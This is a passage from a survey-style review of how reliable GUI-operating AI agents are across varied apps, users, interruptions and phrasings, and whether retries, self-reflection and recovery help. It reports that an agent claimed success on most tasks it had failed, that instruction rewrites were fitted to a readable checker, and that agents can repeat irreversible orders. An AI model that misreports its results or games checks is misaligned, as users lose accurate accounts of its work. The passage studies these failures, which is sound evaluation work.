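Larger changes have larger effects. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, whose appearance and content testers can easily change. They gave seven agents 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in several versions of these apps. Some versions had a dark theme, a black-and-white design or a hard-to-read font. Others had German text, very long descriptions, or misleading text, such as a banner stating that the task was complete. They ran more than 10,000 trials in total.

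Kimi-VL, a small open model, had an average success rate of 63% in the app version where it did best and 4% in the one where it did worst. Stronger models also varied on individual tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75%, and GPT-4o's from zero to 42%. For Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation of success across all versions was more than twice that within a single version. Testers who repeat a task in only one version of an app will therefore overestimate these agents' reliability.

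The extreme figures exaggerate what most users would experience because they compare the best and worst of several versions, some of which contain text written to mislead the agent. Ordinary settings also mattered. UI-TARS did worse with a dark theme and went into nearly twice as many loops. A higher screen resolution usually helped it but lowered its success in the dark theme. German text made some models worse and others better, so testers can't use one difficult version for every agent.

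### The same app with another person's data

Two people with the same phone and apps still see different chats, songs and recommended posts. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) measured how much these differences matter by filling ten apps with content for ten fictional users while keeping the apps' structure the same. Each app had three kinds of task, such as opening a post or playing a song. The target was either an item that all users had or one from the user's own content, and the instruction either named it or described it. This made 120 tasks per user and 1,200 in total.

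Six open models attempted all of them at a temperature of zero with a fixed random seed, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences between users. The models succeeded 50% of the time on average, with rates for individual users ranging from 43.8% to 53.1%. Some of this gap is probably due to chance. Even if all ten users were equally easy to serve and the 720 runs per user were independent, the best and worst results would differ by almost six percentage points on average.

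Park and colleagues found stronger evidence with a stricter measure, counting how often an agent completed the same kind of task for all ten users. This is like pass^10, but with a different user for each run. The rates were only 16.7% to 25.8%, although each agent's average success rate was about 50%. An agent that works for one person may therefore often fail at the same request for someone else.

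Many failures happened in lists of personal content. In one case, the agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling to the correct one. The completion rate for intermediate goals was 12 percentage points lower on screens with user-specific content than on screens that were the same for everyone. Part of that difference may be because finding an item in a long list is harder than pressing a navigation button.

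Training can raise an agent's average success rate without making it more consistent across users. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on successful examples, its success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it completed for all ten users fell from 22.5% to 20%. They then trained it further by comparing its runs for different users and rewarding the successful ones, which raised the success rate to 64.5% and the share completed for all ten users to 27.5%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the training tasks partly from earlier results on the same ten users.

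### Pop-ups, login pages and lost connections

An app can also behave differently from one minute to the next. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks with seven kinds of interruption: an action that has no effect, an unexpected login page, a CAPTCHA, an advertisement, a cookie notice, a slow page and a lost connection. The agent could respond by clicking, waiting or asking a person for help.

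UI-TARS, a model specialized in interfaces, completed 21.6% of 302 ordinary tasks and 4.7% of 197 interrupted ones. CogAgent, another specialized model, completed 14.4% of the ordinary tasks and 2.1% of the interrupted ones. Three general-purpose models completed almost none of either kind.

UI-TARS located the right element about as often in both sets, 62.3% and 61.8% of the time, but its rate of choosing the correct action fell from 35.4% to 28.9%. When a login page appeared on one website, for example, UI-TARS clicked the site's name, which would have sent it back to the login page again and again.

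The two sets contain different tasks, so the interruptions may not explain the whole drop in success. Yang and colleagues also graded each run against a single recorded path, a method that can count valid alternatives as failures. Current models are much better at operating interfaces than the ones tested, and probably better at handling interruptions too.

### Commands with several readings

In one OSWorld task, the agent must make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, but the checker tested for a change to the default for all new documents. Both are reasonable readings of the command, so an agent that switches between them will sometimes fail even if every click is accurate.

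Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the OSWorld instructions to state the criteria for success explicitly. With the new instructions, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 0.454 to 0.576 and Claude's from 0.612 to 0.673. Kimi's rose only from 0.357 to 0.382, though its average success rate improved significantly.

For GPT-5, this effect was much larger than that of the altered desktops. But part of the gain may come from fitting the instructions to the test, because GPT-5 could read the checker's code while rewriting them. One original instruction asked for five addresses in Shenzhen, but the faulty checker accepted only three. The rewritten instruction asked for three, and the success rate rose from zero to 100%, although a user who wanted five addresses would have been no better off.

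Some rewritten instructions also made the work easier. One task was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table using data from Google Scholar. The new version included a link to his profile, so the agent no longer had to search for it. The researchers corrected 25 instructions by hand, 20 because they had become impossible and five because they gave too much away. Still, GPT-5's 12-point gain is probably more than users could get by writing clearer commands, since they can't see a checker's code and don't always know which details the agent will need.

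### Different descriptions of the same widget

Even when a command has only one meaning, people can phrase it in many ways. *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 widgets in desktop screenshots, with about 17 descriptions of each. The same button in Word might be described as "the Omega symbol in the Insert ribbon" or as the button directly to the right of "Equation". A separate test changed the clearest descriptions by adding spelling mistakes, replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing. The table shows how often four of the models clicked outside the target.

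| Model | Different descriptions | Clear descriptions, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.4% | 2.7% |
| Jedi-7B | 77.4% | 7.6% |

Spelling and word choice made little difference for most models. Which feature of the widget the description mentioned mattered more, and models did worst when the description gave only the widget's position relative to other widgets. These miss rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Jandial and colleagues deliberately chose widgets that are easy to confuse with their neighbors.

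A test with one description per widget can miss this weakness. UI-TARS scored 61.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro and Operator only 36.6%, but Operator handled varied descriptions better. Shrinking the screenshot to a window in front of a desktop background also raised Operator's miss rate from 13.5% to 33.1%.

### False alarms in software tests

Inconsistent agents are a particular problem in software testing, where a failed run is supposed to mean that the app has a bug. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, by Salva and Taguelmimt, describes an experiment in which eight language models each carried out tests written in ordinary English, repeating every test 20 times. A test might tell the agent to open a website, click two links and confirm that a certain word appears.

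One instruction was to check that the word "Course" was present four times. Some models took this to mean exactly four times and others at least four times, and a single model could switch between readings from run to run. On a page with five occurrences, the same test would sometimes pass and sometimes report a bug, although the app had not changed.

The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged at least 98% accuracy on each kind of step. But at 98%, if errors are independent, a ten-step test still has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Salva and Taguelmimt set the minimum acceptable accuracy at 93.3%, a level they borrow from industrial quality control. At that rate, half of all ten-step tests would contain an error.

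Some errors don't cause false alarms, because the researchers' software checks before each click whether the necessary widget is on the screen. If it isn't, the test ends as "inconclusive" instead of "failed", so a person can look into it before anyone reports a bug.

Repeating a test and looking for disagreement won't catch every wrong verdict. Salva and Taguelmimt measure how much a model's results vary with

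*σ* = √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of correct results. This is highest when *p* is one half and falls to zero both for a model that is always right and for one that is always wrong. Qwen 3 14B came close to both extremes on different tests. Its repeated runs usually agreed with each other, but on some tests they agreed on the wrong result. Testers therefore need some cases with a known correct answer, including an app with a deliberate bug, to tell a stable agent from a correct one.

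### What a test has to vary

Testers who want to know how an agent will do on real devices should vary the conditions in most of their repeated runs. Running a task on three different desktops takes about as much effort as running it three times on one. A few identical repeats are still useful because they show how much the results vary under the same conditions.

Test conditions should include the settings people use, such as dark themes, other languages, larger text and smaller windows. Test accounts should contain a realistic amount of personal content, including items that are easy to confuse with the target. The commands should come from several people who haven't seen the checker, and the agent should run at the sampling temperature its customers will get.

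Interruptions such as pop-ups are hard to include fairly in a test, because the measured success rate depends on how often they occur. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs without a pop-up and 20% of runs with one. Its overall success rate is 83% if pop-ups appear in 10% of runs, but 55% if they appear in half of them. Testers should report the two rates separately so readers can work out what to expect on the sites they use.

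How much to vary the test conditions also depends on who will use the agent. A company that sells one to the public has to test it with many users' data and devices. Someone who wants an agent for their own phone can test it on that phone, with the same language and apps, over several weeks as messages arrive, pop-ups appear and apps update.

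## Do self-reflection and retries make agents more reliable?

An agent that fails at a command can retry in several ways. These differ in what information the agent has about the failure and where the new attempt starts.

| Method | What the agent has to go on | Where the new attempt starts |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | Only the original command | The original screen |
| Retry with a bare notice | A message that the last attempt failed | The original screen, or the one the failed attempt left behind |
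| Retry with an explanation | A description of what went wrong | The original screen, or the one the failed attempt left behind |
| Self-reflection | Its own review of its actions and the screen | The current screen |
| Recovery to an earlier state | A record of the screen before the error | That earlier screen, once the agent has restored it |
| Choosing the best run | Several finished runs of the same task | A fresh copy of the computer for each run |

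Written self-reflection became widely known through *Reflexion* (2023), in which Noah Shinn and colleagues had an agent write down why an attempt had failed and read the note before trying again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, published the same year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to improve their answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse. An agent using a graphical interface is in a better position, because the interface's response to each action is a kind of feedback.

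### What a useful retry needs

Before an agent can retry a failed action, someone or something has to notice the failure. If the agent presses "Install" and the login screen doesn't change, that suggests the action failed. An order for 10 shares instead of 100 is harder to catch because the confirmation page looks much like the one for a correct order.

A retry also has to start from a state in which success is still possible. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a folder and silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. Without a backup, retrying cannot bring those files back.

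Finally, a retry has to differ in some way from the last attempt. EvoCUA-32B, an open model for computer use, normally runs at a temperature of zero. Bang and colleagues raised the temperature for their experiments because the agent would otherwise have returned to an earlier screen and repeated the same action.

Even a search designed to correct itself can get stuck. Kwak and colleagues report that this happened on crowded screens with many similar elements, such as the list of layers in a design program. Their model sometimes repeated the same wrong coordinates, with high confidence, until it reached the search's error limit.

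Rewording an instruction to fit what is on the screen can improve accuracy. In Kwak and colleagues' system, where a model does the rewording, accuracy rose by 9.6 points on OSWorld-G and 5.2 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. But the added detail can also mislead: a model may find the floppy-disk icon when the instruction is "Save the document", yet fail when the rewritten version mentions a button labeled "Save", because it then looks for that word.

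### A simple model of self-correction

Suppose an agent succeeds at its first attempt with probability *p* and then reviews the result. It notices a failure with probability *d* and repairs a failure it has noticed with probability *r*. After a success, it raises a false alarm with probability *f*, and that alarm leads it to ruin the result with probability *h*. Its final success rate is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*dr* − *pfh*

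Suppose an agent completes 70% of its runs correctly before review (*p* = 0.7). The review detects 60% of the failures (*d* = 0.6), and a retry fixes 40% of those (*r* = 0.4). The review also wrongly flags 10% of the successes (*f* = 0.1), and a retry ruins 30% of those (*h* = 0.3). Reviewing and retrying then repairs 7.2% of all runs and ruins 2.1%, so the success rate rises from 70% to 75.1%.

The same review would harm a better agent, which has fewer failures to repair and more successes to ruin. Reviewing helps only if

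*p*/(1 − *p*) < *dr*/(*fh*)

With these numbers, the right side is 8, so the review helps agents with a first-trial success rate below about 89%. An agent that starts at 95% would drop to about 93%. GPT-4o's 90% in the GUIPilot test is slightly above that threshold.

*GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to *d* and *f*. Models were shown two consecutive screenshots and a description of what the action between them was supposed to achieve, and had to decide whether it had succeeded. The last two columns of the table show the formula applied to these results, with the same invented values for *p*, *r* and *h*.

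| Model | Failures noticed (*d*) | False alarms (*f*) | Success after review, from 70% | Review helps below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 11.6% | 78.1% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 19.8% | 77.0% | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 14.4% | 73.9% | 84% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.9% | 6.6% | 71.8% | 84% |

GPT-4o noticed more failures than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its false alarms would cancel out the advantage. All four models are old, and newer ones probably do better. But the test is also easier than real self-correction. Wu and colleagues made the failed examples by pairing the screenshots with the purpose of a different action, whereas an agent reviewing its own work has to recognize a mistake that it found convincing a moment earlier.

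### Does it help to know that an attempt failed?

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents up to five retries on OSWorld tasks under two conditions. In one, an agent that failed received only a message that the task wasn't complete and that it should try again. In the other, a language model played the user. Using information about the result needed to pass the checker, it wrote two to four sentences about what was wrong, such as an incorrect value or file name, without explaining how to fix it.

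The table compares the success rates with those for a single run, using either the original instruction or the clarified one that states the success criteria.

| Model | Single run | Retries with a bare notice | Retries with explanations | Single run, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.645 | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.731 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.508 | 0.623 | 0.727 | 0.555 |

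A bare notice of failure fixed about 16% of GPT-5's failures, 10% of Claude's and 23% of Kimi's. Explanations fixed 36%, 24% and 45%, respectively. A clearer instruction at the start helped GPT-5 more than five retries with a bare notice did, and helped Claude about as much. Kimi gained more from the retries, perhaps because more of its failures were slips that it could avoid the next time.

Five retries with a bare notice may even have been worse than five fresh starts. In a separate experiment, the same GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of the tasks in at least one of ten runs (pass@10). Each additional run adds less than the one before, so six runs should solve at least 69% of the tasks, compared with 64.5% for one attempt and five retries. After the notice, the agent may have stuck to its old approach or continued from a state that the failed attempt had spoiled.

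Explanations also made the agents more consistent. If an attempt and its retries count as one run, pass^3 rose from 0.454 to 0.632 for GPT-5, from 0.612 to 0.706 for Claude and from 0.357 to 0.634 for Kimi. With explanations, Kimi reliably solved slightly more tasks than Claude did without retries.

These gains depend on a signal that users don't have. The benchmark's checker determined whether each attempt had failed, so the agents caught every failure it recorded and never retried a run it had accepted. In the simple model, *d* was 1 and *f* was 0.

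An agent working alone would miss most of its failures. In tests by Han and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed success in 95.5% of the tasks it failed. If it could retry only the other 4.5% of failures and repaired 24% of them, its success rate would rise by about 0.3 points instead of 7.2. A user can tell the agent which tasks failed by checking every result, but that is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

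### How often do agents notice their own errors?

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark built from failed runs on OSWorld. Experts identified the action where each run went wrong and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The software replays the run through the wrong action and up to five further steps, then the agent under test takes over. A model judges from the agent's first response whether the agent has noticed the error. The table shows some of the results.

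| Agent | Error noticed at takeover | Task completed, one step after the error | Task completed, five steps after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| GPT 5.1 alone | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |

GPT 5.1 detected about a third of the errors with or without Jedi-7B handling the grounding. But it completed far more tasks with Jedi-7B, because correcting an error also requires clicking in the right place. With Jedi-7B, it also completed more tasks one step after the error than its awareness score would suggest, so it must have detected some errors later or worked around them without mentioning them.

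Recovery also depends on the kind of error. On average, existing agents completed 45.4% of the tasks after a typing error, but only 16.7% after misunderstanding the goal and 11.1% after continuing past the end of the task. An agent can see a typing error on the screen, but if it has misunderstood the goal, it will judge its progress by the same misunderstanding.

Errors in ordinary runs are often easier for agents to correct. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs and found that the agents had resolved 725 (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The share was 46% to 66% for three models on OSWorld tasks and 33% for a GPT-5 agent on web tasks. As with GraceBench's recovery scores, these differences can't be used to rank the models by skill at recovery, because each model had a different mix of errors.

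In 172 of the 725 cases, the record contained no clear sign that the agent had recognized the error. For example, Duan and colleagues describe how an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product. A monitor that interrupted an agent at every error would therefore interrupt it unnecessarily about half the time. However, an agent that resolved one error did not necessarily complete the task.

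### Checking a click before committing to it

An agent can also check a click before making it. In *LookAgain* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes a position, and the software marks it with a red dot and ring. The model then receives a close-up of the marked area and can confirm the position, propose another or report that the target isn't on the screen.

This loop made Gemini 3.1 Pro more accurate but Qwen3-VL-8B less accurate, because Qwen changed correct positions to wrong ones. Qwen also confirmed wrong positions. In one example, the models had to find a button whose icon showed small blocks inside a bigger block. Qwen chose the list button next to it and confirmed that choice without giving a reason. Gemini first chose the list button too, but recognized it in the close-up and moved its choice to the left.

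A model can write out its reasoning without actually checking its answer. Zhang and colleagues trained another version of Qwen by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. On the same example, this version wrote that the cursor was directly on the matching button and confirmed the position, which was wrong.

Models can also mistake a correct state for an error. When a model trained by Bu and colleagues was searching an online shop for discounted shirts, a page didn't load completely. The model treated it as the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from there. A rule to wait a few seconds before judging a page might have prevented this.

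### Returning to an earlier state

Restarting a long task means repeating all the steps that went well, with a new chance of error at each. Bang and colleagues therefore tested whether resuming partway through the failed run works better. They took 83 OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and used a language model to find the step where each run first went wrong. The agent then made five new attempts from the beginning and five from each of several later points, such as the step just before the error.

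Resuming from any of the later points solved more tasks than restarting. The advantage was largest with one or two attempts and shrank with more. These gains assume perfect recovery, because the software restored each state by resetting the computer and replaying the recorded actions. A user's own computer, with its email and online accounts, usually can't be reset this way.

In ordinary use, the agent would have to undo its own mistakes. To test this, Bang and colleagues started from successful runs and had a model take one or more wrong actions partway through. The agent then had a few steps to undo them. A recovery counted only if the screen matched the original almost exactly and the remaining actions of the original run still completed the task. The second condition catches damage that the screen doesn't show, such as a changed settings file.

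Agents rarely returned to the earlier state when they simply continued with the task. EvoCUA-32B did so in less than 1% of cases on average. Instructing the agents to return to a given earlier screen raised recovery rates by an average of 17.86 points, and general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gained the most.

The low rates without such an instruction are not directly comparable with the 52% that Duan and colleagues found, because the two studies count different things. If an agent types a date into the wrong field, then types it into the right one and carries on, Duan and colleagues would count the error as resolved as long as the wrong entry no longer got in the way. Bang and colleagues require the agent to restore the earlier screen. The explicit instruction also helps the agent a lot, because it presupposes that someone has noticed the error and chosen a good place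 to return to.

Bang and colleagues then added recovery to full runs on OSWorld. They ran each setting twice, and the table shows the average success rates and the spread between runs.

| Model | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% ± 0.70 | 71.81% ± 1.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% ± 0.64 | 41.56% ± 4.14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% ± 1.55 | 15.74% ± 0.65 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% ± 4.39 | 51.55% ± 2.54 |

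If the figures after "±" are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points for Claude and 3.6 points for EvoCUA, so Claude's gain of 1.5 points and EvoCUA's loss of 3.3 points could both be due to chance. The pattern is plausible because the two models that seemed to lose points were also poor at recovering when instructed to, but two runs are too few to confirm it.

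A separate test with three runs per setting gives slightly better evidence for Qwen3.5-9B. Its success rate rose from 39.4% to 44.3% when the recovery instruction came with a history of the steps up to the target screen. But that was the best of four versions, and the other three gained only 0.8 to 1.7 points.

An incomplete recovery can cause new errors. In one run, the agent had to select some text and then click an alignment button, but after the recovery the pointer was still over the button, and the agent clicked it without selecting the text. In another, the agent assumed that the recovery had worked and tried to scroll through a font menu that was no longer open. Agents should therefore reexamine the screen after a recovery, without relying on what they expect to be there.

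### Training models to correct themselves

Most training data for GUI agents consists of successful runs, which contain few mistakes to learn from. Wu and colleagues found that such training can weaken a model's ability to notice errors. Their starting model, InternVL2.5-8B, recognized 51.1% of failed actions, compared with 21.6% after ordinary interface training and 93.5% after training that included examples of failure and correction. Training mostly on successful runs may be why the specialized models that Bang and colleagues tested were so poor at recovery.

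Wu and colleagues also tested whether telling models about a mistake helps them correct it. When a model clicked outside the target on ScreenSpot-v2, they told it which position was wrong and let it try again, up to twice. For comparison, they measured how often at least one of three independent attempts was correct.

| Model | First attempt | After two informed retries | At least one of three independent attempts |
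|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 72.0% | 75.7% | 80.1% |
| Ordinary interface training | 84.8% | 85.9% | 88.4% |
| Training with corrections | 86.9% | 90.5% | 88.8% |

Knowing about their mistakes helped the models less than simply trying again with some randomness, unless they had been trained on corrections, in which case it helped more. The independent attempts used a temperature of 1, which may have improved their results by making the three clicks more varied.

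On harder phone tasks, the success rate was 14.58% without training on corrections, 23.61% with constructed examples of correction and 34.72% when the model also learned from its own errors on emulated phones. These percentages fit 21, 34 and 50 successes in 144 runs, so the overall rise is too large to be chance, although each of the two increases is only borderline significant on its own. The last stage also taught the model the right action for each step where it had made an error, so better reflection doesn't account for all of the rise.

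Training an agent on too many error corrections can lower its success rate. Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 steps and varied the share of steps in which an agent recognizes and corrects an error. The model's average success rate on OSWorld was 18.5% with no such steps, 21.4% with 10%, and 14.8% with 30%. A model trained on frequent corrections may learn to look for errors where there are none.

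At the best setting, the share of tasks that the model solved in all four runs rose from 8.6% to 14.1%, while its average success rate rose by only 2.9 points. Training on corrections seems to have turned many tasks that the model solved only some of the time into tasks that it solved every time.

LookAgain's gains are harder to attribute to checking. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 47.1% to 60.2%, but a version with reinforcement learning and no second look reached 55.7%. The second look can therefore account for at most 4.5 of the 13.1 points. Some of those 4.5 points may instead come from the roughly 70,000 examples written by Gemini 3.1 Pro on which Zhang and colleagues first trained LookAgain.

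### Choosing the best of several runs

Another approach is to let the agent attempt the same task several times on separate copies of the computer and keep the best result. The possible gain is large, since GPT-5's pass@10 was about 20 points above its one-trial rate. For each of 20,000 training tasks, Bu and colleagues collected 68 runs, some of which branched off from earlier runs. Qwen3-VL-Plus solved 55.3% of the tasks at least once, although only 25.6% of its runs succeeded.

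However, someone has to pick out the successful run. The best judge in the tests by Sun and colleagues accepted 91.1% of the successful runs and 11.1% of the failed ones. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each run of a task, such a judge makes independent errors, and the user takes any run the judge accepts, the result would be correct 50% of the time with one run, 70% with two, 80% with three and 89% with ten.

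More runs can't raise the success rate beyond 89%, because about one in nine of the runs the judge accepts is a failure. On a task where the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, fewer than half of the accepted runs would be correct. Selection is therefore less dependable on hard tasks, where users need it most. The judge's errors also aren't independent in practice, because a judge that misinterprets the task will make the same mistake about every run.

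The 55.3% figure may also be too high, because a model judged which runs succeeded, and over 68 runs, counting even a few failures as successes can noticeably raise the rate.

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for single clicks, revising one proposed position works better than choosing among several. LookAgain, which revises, scored 73.0% on OSWorld-G, while a system of similar size that proposes several positions and has a critic choose one scored 59.6%. The two systems were trained differently, though, so the gap may have little to do with revising versus choosing.

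### What retries cost

Retries multiply the time and money a task takes. With five retries allowed, GPT-5 must have averaged about three attempts per task, assuming it used all its retries before giving up. Retrying with only a notice of failure therefore roughly tripled the time and money spent, for a gain of 6.9 points. At least 84% of the extra attempts went to tasks the agent never completed. Developers could avoid many of these attempts by stopping earlier, since an agent that has failed a task three times in the same way will probably fail a fourth time.

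Checking every click also adds time and gives the model more input to process. The search by Kwak and colleagues took an average of 21.5 seconds to find one widget, so in a ten-click task an agent would spend more than three and a half minutes on pointing alone. They attribute the delay to their unoptimized research setup and expect a commercial version to be much faster. LookAgain adds another close-up to the model's input in each round, for up to six rounds, and uses more rounds for small targets.

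Training moves part of the cost to the developer. Bu and colleagues spent about $48,100 and 16 days generating their runs, but the trained agent corrects itself as it works and needs no other extra attempts.

The most serious risk of retrying is repeating an action that can't be undone. Suppose the agent in the simple model places an order for shares, reviews the result and tries again whenever it believes the order failed. With the illustrative values, it would correctly detect a failure in 18% of all runs and wrongly report one in 7%. More than a quarter of its retries would therefore follow an order that had gone through, and each could buy the shares a second time.

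The share of alarms that are false grows as agents improve. If the first attempt succeeds 95% of the time and the review is no better than before, about three-quarters of the alarms are false. Before repeating a purchase, payment or message, an agent should look for evidence that the first attempt succeeded, such as an entry in the order history or the sent mail folder. If it can't find out, it should ask the user.
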